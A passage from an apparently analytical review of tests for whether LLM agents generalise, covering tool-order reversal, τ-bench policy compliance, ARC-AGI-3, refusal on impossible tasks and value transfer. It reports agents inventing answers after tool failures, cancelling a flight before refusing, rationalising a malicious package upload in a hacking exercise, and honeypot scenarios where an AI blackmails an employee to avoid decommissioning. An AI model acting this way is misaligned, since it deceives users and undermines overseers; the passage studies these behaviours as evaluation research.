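counted over solvable tasks. The RL agent's average on the original tasks is 2.68 calls, and the SFT agent's is 2.88. The table shows what happened with each shortcut, assuming that the published usage figures are percentages of all calls.

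| Shortcut | SFT: share of calls | RL: share of calls | RL: chain length | RL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name to phone number | 0.5% | 4.3% | 2.69 | 90.34% |
| Coordinates to name | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.55 | 92.50% |
| Phone number to coordinates | 1.1% | 14.5% | 2.49 | 87.73% |

The SFT agent mostly ignored the shortcuts and kept using its old routes, which evidently still worked. Lv and colleagues write that the RL agent "successfully abandons" the memorised sequence, and print a transcript in which it finds the phone number in one call. Over the whole test, however, that shortcut didn't reduce the agent's average chain length.

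Even the shortcut that the RL agent used most, the phone-to-coordinates tool, saved fewer calls than it should have. The agent called it about 320 times, and each call could have replaced two others, but the total number of calls fell by only about 170, so the agent must have made many calls that it no longer needed. It also got 32 fewer questions right than on the original tasks. Lv and colleagues don't report how many questions each shortcut suits, so we don't know what share of the opportunities the agent took.

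Using a shortcut also doesn't prove that an agent is planning. The untuned model made 27.7% of its calls to the coordinates-to-name tool, four times the RL agent's share, but its chains got slightly longer. A short chain doesn't always indicate efficiency either, because an agent that gives up early makes few calls.

### Reversing the order of the tools

The third test is the hardest of the three. In training, the tools that convert one identifier into another form a ring that runs in one direction:

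name → coordinates → phone number → name

In the test, the ring runs the other way:

name → phone number → coordinates → name

Suppose a user gives the coordinates of one place and the name of another, and asks for the distance between them. In training, the agent looks up the coordinates of the named place and passes both pairs to the distance tool. After the reversal, no tool turns a name directly into coordinates. The agent has to call the new `search_tel_by_name`, use the phone number to get the coordinates, and then calculate the distance. The question doesn't involve phone numbers, so an agent will see that it needs one only by working backwards from the coordinates to the tool that now supplies them.

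The reversal makes some tasks longer and others shorter:

| Question | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from given coordinates to a named place | name → coordinates → distance (2 calls) | name → phone → coordinates → distance (3 calls) |
| Ticket price, given a phone number | phone → name → price (2 calls) | phone → coordinates → name → price (3 calls) |
| Coordinates of a named place | name → coordinates (1 call) | name → phone → coordinates (2 calls) |
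| Phone number of a named place | name → coordinates → phone (2 calls) | name → phone (1 call) |

The SFT agent scored 39.66% and the RL agent 43.64%, each about 48% of its closed baseline. They lost 375 and 420 questions, more than in any perception or interaction test. The 4-point difference could be due to chance, so RL's advantage with a new discount factor did not extend to a new order of tools.

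Performance on the affected questions was probably worse than these scores suggest. About 32% of the questions need only one call, and the reversal doesn't affect many of those, such as a request for the district of a named place. If the RL agent answered every one-call question correctly, it got only about 18% of the others right. The 18% is a rough estimate because the reversal means some one-call questions need more calls and some two-call questions need only one.

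The untuned model scored 20.23%, which is 69% of its baseline. This comparison doesn't establish that training made the agents worse at planning. With a baseline of 29%, the untuned model probably solved mostly short questions, many of which are unaffected. Both trained agents still answered about twice as many questions correctly as the untuned model.

Lv and colleagues conclude that both agents learned a fixed order of actions and "hallucinate" the old connections between tools. They cite their transcripts, but none of the transcripts they print are from this test, and they don't report the invalid-call rates for it. Their explanation is plausible, because paraphrasing a single tool's name reduced the RL agent's performance very little, so unfamiliar names alone are unlikely to explain the drop in performance. But the RL agent's average chain length also fell, from 2.68 to 1.81 calls. Some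 of this may be legitimate, since a name now leads directly to a phone number. The agent may also have often stopped too soon, which is a different failure from following the old order.

The checkpoint scores complicate the view that the agent becomes steadily more rigid during training. The SFT agent scored 16.93% on the reversed tasks after 200 steps, 13.41% after 400, 15.11% after 600 and 39.66% after 800. Over the last 200 steps, it answered 216 more questions correctly on the reversed tasks but only six more on the original ones. The RL agent's score on the reversed tasks stayed between 41% and 45% from step 80 onwards, while its baseline rose from about 74% to 91%.

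The SFT agent's jump might be real, an accident of one checkpoint, or an error in the records. Lv and colleagues report two different sets of losses for this agent on the same test. Their detailed results give losses of 48.6, 67.4, 66.5 and 42.6 points at the four checkpoints, while a summary table for a training method they propose gives 39.9, 32.5, 33.0 and 28.0. Expressing the losses as percentages of the baseline doesn't reconcile the two sets. Both show a large loss, but its size and its course over training are uncertain.

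### Obeying a written policy

These tests give the agent no reason to break a rule. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier, tests whether an agent follows a company's policy when a customer gives it a reason not to, for example by asking for a refund.

The benchmark puts the policy document, word for word, into the agent's instructions. A second language model plays the customer, following a script. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and can change them, for instance by cancelling a booking. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's replies contain required text. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each written so that only one outcome is correct under the policy.

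Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide the customer through some steps it can't perform itself. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on making agents comply with policies, divides τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act. An agent that always refuses, or always does what the customer asks, therefore can't score well on both kinds.

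However, the database check has a serious weakness, because an agent that does nothing can pass it. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the policy forbids a refund and refuse. The database should then be unchanged, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks in the original τ-bench. The stricter pass^k measure doesn't expose this problem, because an agent that never acts gets the same result on every trial of a task.

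*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) says that any agent that violates the policy scores zero, even if the customer gets what they asked for. With a check of this kind, that can be true only for violations that show up in the database or the required text. If the policy requires the agent to confirm a change with the customer first, an agent that makes the right change without confirming it still ends up with the right database. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a benchmark that records every step but scores only final success supports a narrower claim than one that scores the process. τ²-bench goes some way towards scoring the process by adding natural-language conditions that must also hold.

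Agents can also lose points because of errors in the test itself. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* examines a retail task in which the simulated customer invents an instruction in its first message. An agent that faithfully carries out the invented request will fail. As noted earlier, other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has included many corrections from outside contributors in τ³-bench, the 2026 version. The corrections remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and repair impossible constraints. Scores from before and after these corrections are not directly comparable.

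By April 2026, Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, listed τ-bench scores of 88.2% for Step-3.5-Flash and 87.4% for GLM-4.7. Some of the site's figures come from the models' developers, and newer models have since come out. The benchmark's newer banking tasks, in which the agent also has to search documents, were much harder. Sierra reported about 63 points of room for improvement on these tasks, which implies a best score of about 37%. A low score on them may reflect poor searching as much as failure to follow the rules.

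An agent could get a perfect score on a familiar policy without reading it. The policy for each industry is the same from task to task, and developers have had the airline and retail versions since 2024. The agent could have learned the usual outcomes in training, just as OpenAgent's SFT agent learned the usual discount. Test tasks can also leak directly into the examples in an agent's instructions. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 for this reason.

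Testers could use the counterfactual method here by changing one clause, such as shortening the period in which customers may cancel, and checking whether the agent's decisions change only for the affected bookings. This would test the first two abilities together. It would still provide little evidence about normative principles, which are supposed to guide an agent where no clause applies.

### Discovering a rule through experiments

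A hidden-rule test gives the agent no written rule. The agent has to choose actions that reveal how the environment works, form a hypothesis and revise it when the evidence contradicts it.

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RULEARN, a set of 300 text puzzles of this kind. In the "reactor" puzzles, the agent combines strings of letters to produce a target string, without knowing how the reactor combines them. If it tries A + B and gets AB, it has learned very little, because the reactor could be simply joining the strings, or it could be joining single letters but inserting the second string into the middle of a longer first one. Trying AB + C tells it much more, because simple joining gives ABC, insertion gives ACB and reversed joining gives CAB.

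In another group of puzzles, the agent works out the password to a door from paintings in a gallery. Each digit is the number of paintings of one type, such as oils, in a particular colour. The door shows which digits of a guess are right, but the relevant colour changes after every three failed attempts, so trying every combination won't work. In the remaining puzzles, the agent has to find the unknown numbers in mathematical functions. It sees the output for each input it chooses, and has to choose inputs that make the numbers easy to find.

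An agent may fail such a puzzle because it never finds the rule or because it can't apply the rule once found. To separate these causes, He and colleagues ran a control in which they told the agent the rule. If the agent still fails, it has trouble applying the rule. The control works well for the reactor and the gallery. It separates the two causes less cleanly in the function puzzles, because the agent is told the form of each function but still has to experiment to find the numbers.

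They also compared an ordinary agent with one that had to write down a hypothesis and a plan, and revise them as results came in. The second agent had a roughly 10% higher success rate and repeated 30.2% fewer actions. Compared with 50 human participants, the models explored inefficiently, had trouble designing tests of their hypotheses, and tended to keep a first guess that the evidence contradicted. The models were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones, so these weaknesses reflect the state of the art in 2024.

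### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that hides the goal as well as the rules. François Chollet, whose levels of generalisation came up at the start, co-founded the organisation and designed the benchmark. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but it is not told what these actions do or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the agent to combine what it has learned.

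The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. They had reason to worry about familiarity because, when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, it used the correct number codes for the benchmark's colours, although the prompt contained neither the codes nor the benchmark's name. For ARC-AGI-3, they published 25 easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 others private.

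The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²,

with a cap for agents that are much faster than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves but pays heavily for careless experiments. A low score can therefore mean that an agent found the rule slowly, not that it never found it.

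The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them completed it, so an average person may not be able to solve them all. The baseline h for a level comes only from people who finished that level, so those who got stuck don't affect it.

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but by December some had reached or approached 100%. The table gives scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's own tests, as reported in its paper, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The Brazilian site TecStudio reported GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

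| Model | Time of result | Standard set-up | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the system condenses long histories to make them fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that works out what a key does and then loses that reasoning may have to press the key again, and each extra action lowers the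 score. The standard column therefore measures note-taking as well as discovery.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. This seems right if the question is what a model can find out for itself, because specially built software can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. In the foundation's early tests, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

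The foundation takes the first of those results as evidence that models can perceive the grids well enough but have difficulty with the reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that performance depends mainly on perception. The jump to 97.1% doesn't show which view is right, because a program that supplies a strategy may also make the grid easier to interpret.

There is better evidence that the strongest models discover rules. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, which would be very hard to do by trial and error. ARC Prize also observed it writing the game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and using them to plan. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gave a smaller open model a similar routine. The model tests hypotheses with short series of actions and keeps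 files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. One version scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. However, Frieder built the system for these benchmarks and credits many components besides the files.

ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalent of RULEARN's control, in which the agent receives the rule. Testers could easily add one by describing a game's mechanics and goal to the model before it plays. For a model such as Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 49.8% in the standard set-up, this would show how much of the shortfall comes from failing to find the rules and how much from failing to carry out a plan. It would also connect the benchmark to the other two abilities, because an agent can currently score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without reading a written rule or obeying one that a customer wants it to break.

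## Testing task-level principles with impossible tasks and new domains

In every test described so far, the task has a right answer and the agent works in the kind of setting it trained for. OpenAgent's fourth level, internalisation, removes one of these conditions at a time. The refusal tests give the agent a task it can't complete, which it should report. The domain test replaces questions about places in a city with questions about medical facilities. Lv and colleagues treat success on these tests as evidence that an agent has learned task-level principles, such as stopping when there is no solution.

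### Two ways to make a task impossible

In the first refusal test, Lv and colleagues deleted necessary information from the requests, and people checked the results. Some of the altered requests are visibly broken, such as "What is the adname for?" ("adname" is the database's term for a district). The SFT agent called no tool and answered that the district name was "adname". The RL agent looked up a place called "?", got an error and answered "Unknown".

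In another request, the second point had a longitude but no latitude. The RL agent used the first point's latitude and reported a distance of 8,312.0 metres. The call was valid and the tool returned a real distance, so the tool error rate would not reveal this mistake.

In the second test, a necessary tool returns a fatal error and no other tool can replace it. Lv and colleagues ran it with the distance tool, the coordinate lookup and the adult price tool. The invented distances described at the start come from this test, in which an SFT agent answered 10,343.2 metres and an RL agent answered 10,000. In a third transcript, an RL agent correctly answered that it could not calculate the distance with the available tools.

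The two inventions carry different risks. A person who reads the RL agent's full reply learns that 10,000 metres is an assumption, but a program that extracts only the marked final answer gets 10000.0 with no warning.

### Counting refusals

The measure for both tests is the refusal rate:

RR = number of refusals / number of impossible tasks.

Refusals vary in wording, so Lv and colleagues had another language model, ByteDance's DouBao, judge from each interaction history whether the agent had refused. They don't report how often DouBao agreed with human judges. It evidently seldom labels a confident answer as a refusal, because the SFT agent's refusal rate on fatal errors was between 0.0% and 0.3% at every checkpoint. How it classifies half-refusals, such as an estimate with an apology, matters more for the untuned model, whose refusal rate was 12.2%.

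Lv and colleagues give the RL agent's refusal rate only in a chart and describe its ability to refuse as limited. They also say that it acknowledged errors at a "notably high" rate, again without giving a number. From the transcripts, they conclude that the SFT agent does not notice the error, while the RL agent notices it and answers anyway. That seems right for the printed cases, although an SFT agent did notice and discuss an error in one of the interaction tests.

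An agent that refuses every request gets a refusal rate of 100%, so the rate needs to be reported alongside the share of solvable tasks that the agent refuses. Lv and colleagues don't report that share.

### Rewards that assume a solution

Lv and colleagues attribute the RL agent's behaviour to its reward, which gave a well-formatted refusal no more than an invented answer. That alone gives the agent little reason to prefer inventing one. Errors during training probably had a stronger influence. Whenever the agent got an error in training, some other call would have worked, so it could earn the full reward only by continuing. It may therefore have learned to continue after any error.

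This can't be the whole explanation, since the SFT agent almost never refused even though it received no rewards. Training on examples that never ended in a refusal was apparently enough for that agent.

Mathematics provides more direct evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used RL to train four models on competition problems, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model behind OpenAgent's agents. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less.

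*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary details, and others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Those two had learned to reason by imitating examples, so the result is only weak evidence about RL. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. It abstained less after the stage that used RL with automatically checked answers.

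Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, the same pattern that Lv and colleagues describe in the RL agent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognise that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. The models in these studies are now old. The Llama model that judged the AbstentionBench responses was also right on only 88% of a hand-checked sample.

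### Adding impossible tasks to the training data

Lv and colleagues propose a remedy for SFT, which they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT). The training method stays the same, but the data become

D_PAFT = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean),

where D_clean is the set of ordinary demonstrations, G alters them, and α is the altered share, normally 0.3.

G alters examples in three ways. The first inserts unexpected feedback after a tool call, such as advice to use another tool, and then demonstrates the right response. The second replaces a tool call's result with a fatal error and ends the example with an explicit refusal. The third rewords tool names and documentation or adds noise to them.

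Lv and colleagues also trained agents with one kind of alteration at a time. The table gives these agents' refusal rates on fatal errors after 800 training steps.

| Alterations in the training data | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback only | 1.7% |
| Altered names and documentation only | 2.1% |
| Fatal errors only | 99.2% |
| All three | 99.6% |

The fatal-error examples account for nearly all of the effect. Practice in recovering from errors barely improved refusal, although both require the agent to notice that a tool has failed.

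### A principle or a covered case

The PAFT agent may have learned the principle of stopping whenever no route to the answer remains, or only to refuse after a certain kind of error. Its refusals for places it had never seen support the principle, as does the fact that it didn't treat every error as final. When an error message named a substitute tool, the agent trained on all three alterations lost only 5.3% of its baseline score, so it must usually have continued. The untuned model's 12.2% also suggests that the model already had some ability to refuse, which the examples brought out.

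But a much simpler rule, calling the substitute if the message names one and otherwise refusing, would produce the same scores. The two rules give different results when a tool returns a plain error and the substitute appears only in the tool list. OpenAgent contains that test at the interaction level, but Lv and colleagues don't report how PAFT agents did on it or on requests with missing information.

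The result for the agent trained only on fatal errors doesn't answer the question either. When a message named a substitute, this agent lost 36.5%, compared with the 45.3% reported for ordinary SFT. The smaller loss doesn't show that learning to refuse did no harm, because the ordinary SFT agent already failed most questions that needed the broken tool. If the new agent had refused all of those questions, its score would hardly have changed.

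Lv and colleagues write that they generated the altered examples without knowing which variations the tests used. This may be true of the wording, but the refusal examples and the refusal test present the same situation, an unrecoverable error with no alternative tool. Lv and colleagues themselves conclude that the failure to refuse is "strongly tied" to missing training data. At present, the simplest reading is that PAFT added a case that the training data had lacked.

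Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that refusal learned in one domain can spread to another. They replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a key number, and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unsolvable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary RL, even though this training had included no such questions.

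Shi and colleagues' study again lacks a count of unnecessary refusals. All five of its answerable test sets were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well on them. Accuracy on these sets stayed the same or fell by up to seven points. The effect also depended on the model. A smaller one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4% of the unsolvable word problems with the same 10% mixture.

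### Scoring both sides of the boundary

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that tests which score only completed tasks build a "compliance bias" into agents. Bench2Robust, which includes impossible episodes in training but doesn't score them, is open to this criticism. A test that scored only refusals would bias agents towards refusing.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a task that the agent should complete and a copy with one change that makes completion wrong or impossible. The agent gets credit only if it completes the first and either declines the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that refuses at random with probability q gets both tasks right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

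Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and declined 59.1% of those they should decline. How well a model completed tasks did not predict how well it declined them. Within a pair, a model that completed the first task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the second.

Some of the eight kinds of change closely resemble OpenAgent's two refusal tests. The table shows how often four of the models declined the impossible version of a task, counting only pairs in which the model had completed the solvable version.

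| Model | A detail is missing from the request | No suitable tool is on the list | A tool fails during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.0% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 100.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.4% | 85.5% | 31.0% |

A model that had learned one general lesson about impossible tasks should do about equally well in all three columns, if the signs of impossibility are equally easy to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro always declined when the tool was absent from the start, but continued in about 40% of cases when a tool failed midway. GPT-5.2 did better with failing tools than with absent ones. Each kind of change has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences may be due to chance. The gaps for Gemini and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss, and suggest that these models recognise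 particular kinds of impossibility and that a high score on one kind is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

In the tests where the problem appeared only during the task, agents had received the tool result that revealed the problem in 74% of the failures, but carried on anyway. This suggests that the failures were not usually caused by agents failing to notice the problem.

Liu and colleagues also check what the agent did, because an agent can refuse after it has already acted. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A judge that read only the final message might count this as a proper refusal. OpenAgent has no such cases, because its tools only look things up or calculate.

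### A test that would decide

Testers could check whether an agent has learned the principle by training it to refuse one kind of impossible task and testing it on others. OpenAgent has almost everything needed for this test. The agent trained only on fatal errors is a suitable starting point, but its training should also include errors it can overcome, so that it can't succeed by refusing after every error. The table lists the responses expected from an agent that checks whether the task can still be completed and from one that has learned to stop at a familiar message.

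| Test task | Right response | Agent that checks for a route | Agent that stops at a familiar message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error, worded as in training | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Empty result, no substitute | Refuse | Refuses | Invents an answer |
| Missing information | Refuse or ask | Refuses or asks | Invents an answer |
| Familiar error, substitute on the list | Switch tools | Switches | Refuses |
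| Unaltered task | Answer | Answers | Answers |

The first and last rows can't distinguish the two agents, and the published evidence on PAFT's refusals comes from the first row. The fourth row matters most because it differs from the first only in the tool list, so an agent can pass both only by checking what the remaining tools can do.

Testers should then report

discrimination = refusal rate on impossible tasks − refusal rate on solvable tasks

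separately for each kind of impossibility. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that never refuses. The experiment should also run in the other direction, with training on missing information and testing on broken tools, and with several training seeds. If refusal spreads both ways while solvable tasks remain unaffected, "principle" would be a fair description. This would still concern only the recognition of impossible tasks, and an agent could pass without holding honesty as a value.

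A partial result would also be informative. An agent that learned to refuse after error messages might also refuse after empty results, but not when a request is incomplete. It would then have learned to refuse when tools return nothing useful, which is broader than responding to one message but narrower than recognising when a task can't be solved.

### From places to medical facilities

Lv and colleagues describe OpenAgent's domain test as a move from address queries to medical registration.

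| Agent | Closed baseline | Medical version | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 29.32% | 26.82% | 91.5% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.27% | 59.20% | 72.0% |
| RL, 280 steps | 91.36% | 87.84% | 96.2% |

The SFT agent answered 203 fewer questions correctly in the medical version than in the original setting, while the RL agent answered 31 fewer, one of the clearest differences between the two agents. The untuned model also kept most of its score, so the medical version is probably not much harder in itself. SFT seems to have made the agent dependent on the original setting.

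But the new domain is very close to the old one. Each of the twelve medical tools corresponds to exactly one original tool, and the new names often reveal the function:

| Original tool | Medical tool |
|---|---|
| `search_map_coordinates` | `get_medical_facility_coords` |
| `reverse_geocoding` | `reverse_medical_geocoding` |
| `get_adult_cost_by_name` | `get_checkup_cost_by_name` |
| `calculate_distance_by_coords` | `calculate_ambulance_route_distance` |

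None of the twelve tools registers a patient, books an appointment or finds a doctor. Lv and colleagues give "search-select-confirm" as an example of a structure that an agent might carry over, but none of the tools selects or confirms anything. The medical tests may also share some data with the perception tests. In both the printed medical transcript and an ordinary transcript from the perception tests, the agent looks up "tyxbwszy" and gets the coordinates 116.350646, 40.222574.

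The domain test therefore mostly tests perception, and in one respect it does this better than the perception-level tests, because all twelve names change together and the agent can't find a renamed tool by elimination. The RL agent still keeps 96.2% of its score, which is good evidence that it doesn't need the original names, at least when the new ones are informative.

Transfer to the medical domain is much weaker evidence of a task-level principle. The medical tools keep the original order of look-ups, so an agent that had memorised this order would pass. When Lv and colleagues reversed the order in the reasoning tests, the RL agent retained only 48% of its score. The agent may therefore be applying the same fixed order in the medical domain.

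### The mislabelled column in the PAFT results

The main table of PAFT results contains further evidence that the domain test is largely about names, although a labelling error hides it. Lv and colleagues say that the table's level-3 column reports the test with reversed tools, but its figures for ordinary SFT match the detailed results for the domain test, not those for the reversed-tools test. The last two columns below are recomputed by subtracting 100 from each retention percentage in the detailed results.

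| Agent | PAFT table, "level 3" | Domain test | Reversed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −8.5 | −8.5 | −31.0 |
| SFT, 200 steps | −39.9 | −39.9 | −74.2 |
| SFT, 400 steps | −32.5 | −32.5 | −83.4 |
| SFT, 600 steps | −33.0 | −33.0 | −81.5 |
| SFT, 800 steps | −28.0 | −28.0 | −51.8 |

All five figures match the domain test to one decimal place, which can't be a coincidence. There are no detailed results to check the column's figures for PAFT agents against. If they also come from the domain test, PAFT reduced the loss there from 28.0% to 9.8%, and its effect on reversed tools is unknown. If they come from the reversed tools, the table compares results from two different tests. Either way, the table doesn't show that PAFT helps agents plan with a new order of tools.

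The results of training with each alteration alone suggest that the PAFT figures also come from the domain test. The loss was 27.0% with only unexpected feedback and 31.7% with only fatal errors, both close to the 28.0% for ordinary SFT on the domain test. With only altered names and documentation, it was 10.6%. If these figures do come from the domain test, practice with renamed tools removed most of the loss, as one would expect if the "new domain" was difficult mainly because of its new names.

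The level-2 column should report the test where a message names a substitute, but its figure for the untuned model is −8.5, whereas the detailed results for the three tools are −19.8, −22.5 and −20.9. The SFT figures don't match any of the three tools either. PAFT's small loss of 5.3% on that test, which supports the case for a principle, is therefore less certain.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

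Two studies from 2026 test transfer between environments that differ in much more than names. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent with RL in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The environments are an online shop (WebShop), a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They again used GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of their two models.

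Within one environment, the agents generalised well. The 7B model solved 17.4% of the hard WebShop tasks before training and 77.5% after training only on easy ones. Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Averaged over the five training environments, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment it had trained on and about 3 points in the others.

That small average combines large rises and large falls. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's BabyAI score rose from 67.00 to 88.79, but its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Across both models, performance fell in 12 of the 40 cases where a model was trained in one environment and tested in another. OpenAgent's domain test, which maps tools one-to-one, shows no such losses.

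Xi and colleagues relate transfer to differences in background knowledge and in the form of observations and actions. BabyAI requires no world knowledge and lists the valid actions at every step, while WebShop requires world knowledge and provides no list. An agent trained in BabyAI might come to depend on the list. However, the smaller 3B model had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, so these differences alone can't explain the larger model's result. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts per task, which reduces chance variation in testing but not in training, so another training run might give a different result for either model.

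In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. They repeated the training with three seeds. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the training environment rose as RL continued, while scores in unseen environments fell.

They then found that agents transferred better after training in environments that gave them more information to process and required longer or more difficult plans. Resemblance to the test environment was less closely associated with transfer. For example, agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did better in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, than agents trained in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld involve much the same handling of objects.

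Such a correlation could easily be accidental with only four environments, so Liu, Guan and colleagues tested one of the two properties directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant content to what the agent observed during training, without changing the tasks. This consistently improved performance in unseen environments. The same change would be easy to try in OpenAgent, whose RL agent lost 30 points when requests contained irrelevant text.

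They also found a drawback to preparing a model with demonstrations before RL. Performance stayed stable in the environments the demonstrations covered, even after RL elsewhere, but dropped significantly in environments the demonstrations left out. A developer who tested only the covered environments would conclude that the agent generalises well.

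## Testing whether stated values carry over to new situations

Agents transfer skills unevenly from one environment to another, and they may transfer values unevenly too. A developer can train an agent to be honest or to avoid harming bystanders, but the agent will still meet situations that its training did not cover.

### Rules and normative principles

Rules such as τ-bench's refund policies specify the cases they cover, so a tester can compare an agent's conduct with the text. A normative principle such as honesty has no list of cases, so researchers have to test whether an agent follows it in situations that the training didn't cover, and agree beforehand on what counts as acting well.

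Suppose an agent takes part in a hacking exercise under the rule that it must not attack any system outside the exercise network. It could publish a malicious package on a public website from which its target downloads software. This could defeat the rule's purpose, which is to keep harm inside the exercise, because strangers may download the package too. On a literal reading, though, the agent has attacked nobody outside the network, because the website lets anyone publish. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' conduct, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, quotes this excuse from simulated tests: "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

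A stricter rule against any contact with outside systems would forbid the upload, but it would also forbid asking the website to remove a harmful package that had already been uploaded, which the agent ought to do. An agent that understands the rule's purpose can get both cases right, while following either wording to the letter can lead to a mistake in one of them.

Testers often choose acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as blackmail, to avoid disputes about whether the model acted wrongly. This makes scoring more reliable, but such tests measure whether a model avoids a clearly wrong act when it has an incentive to commit it. The results are weaker evidence of how the model would judge a difficult case.

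### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

To find out whether a model can learn a principle, developers can train one copy on examples of good behaviour and another on the reasons for it, then test both in situations that differ from the training in topic, format and stakes. If the second copy learned something from the reasons that the first didn't learn from the examples, it should do better.

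*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that come close to this design. They used three "honeypots", which are fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to do wrong. In one, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Another offers a chance to sabotage research, and the third a chance to frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over the three scenarios.

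| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
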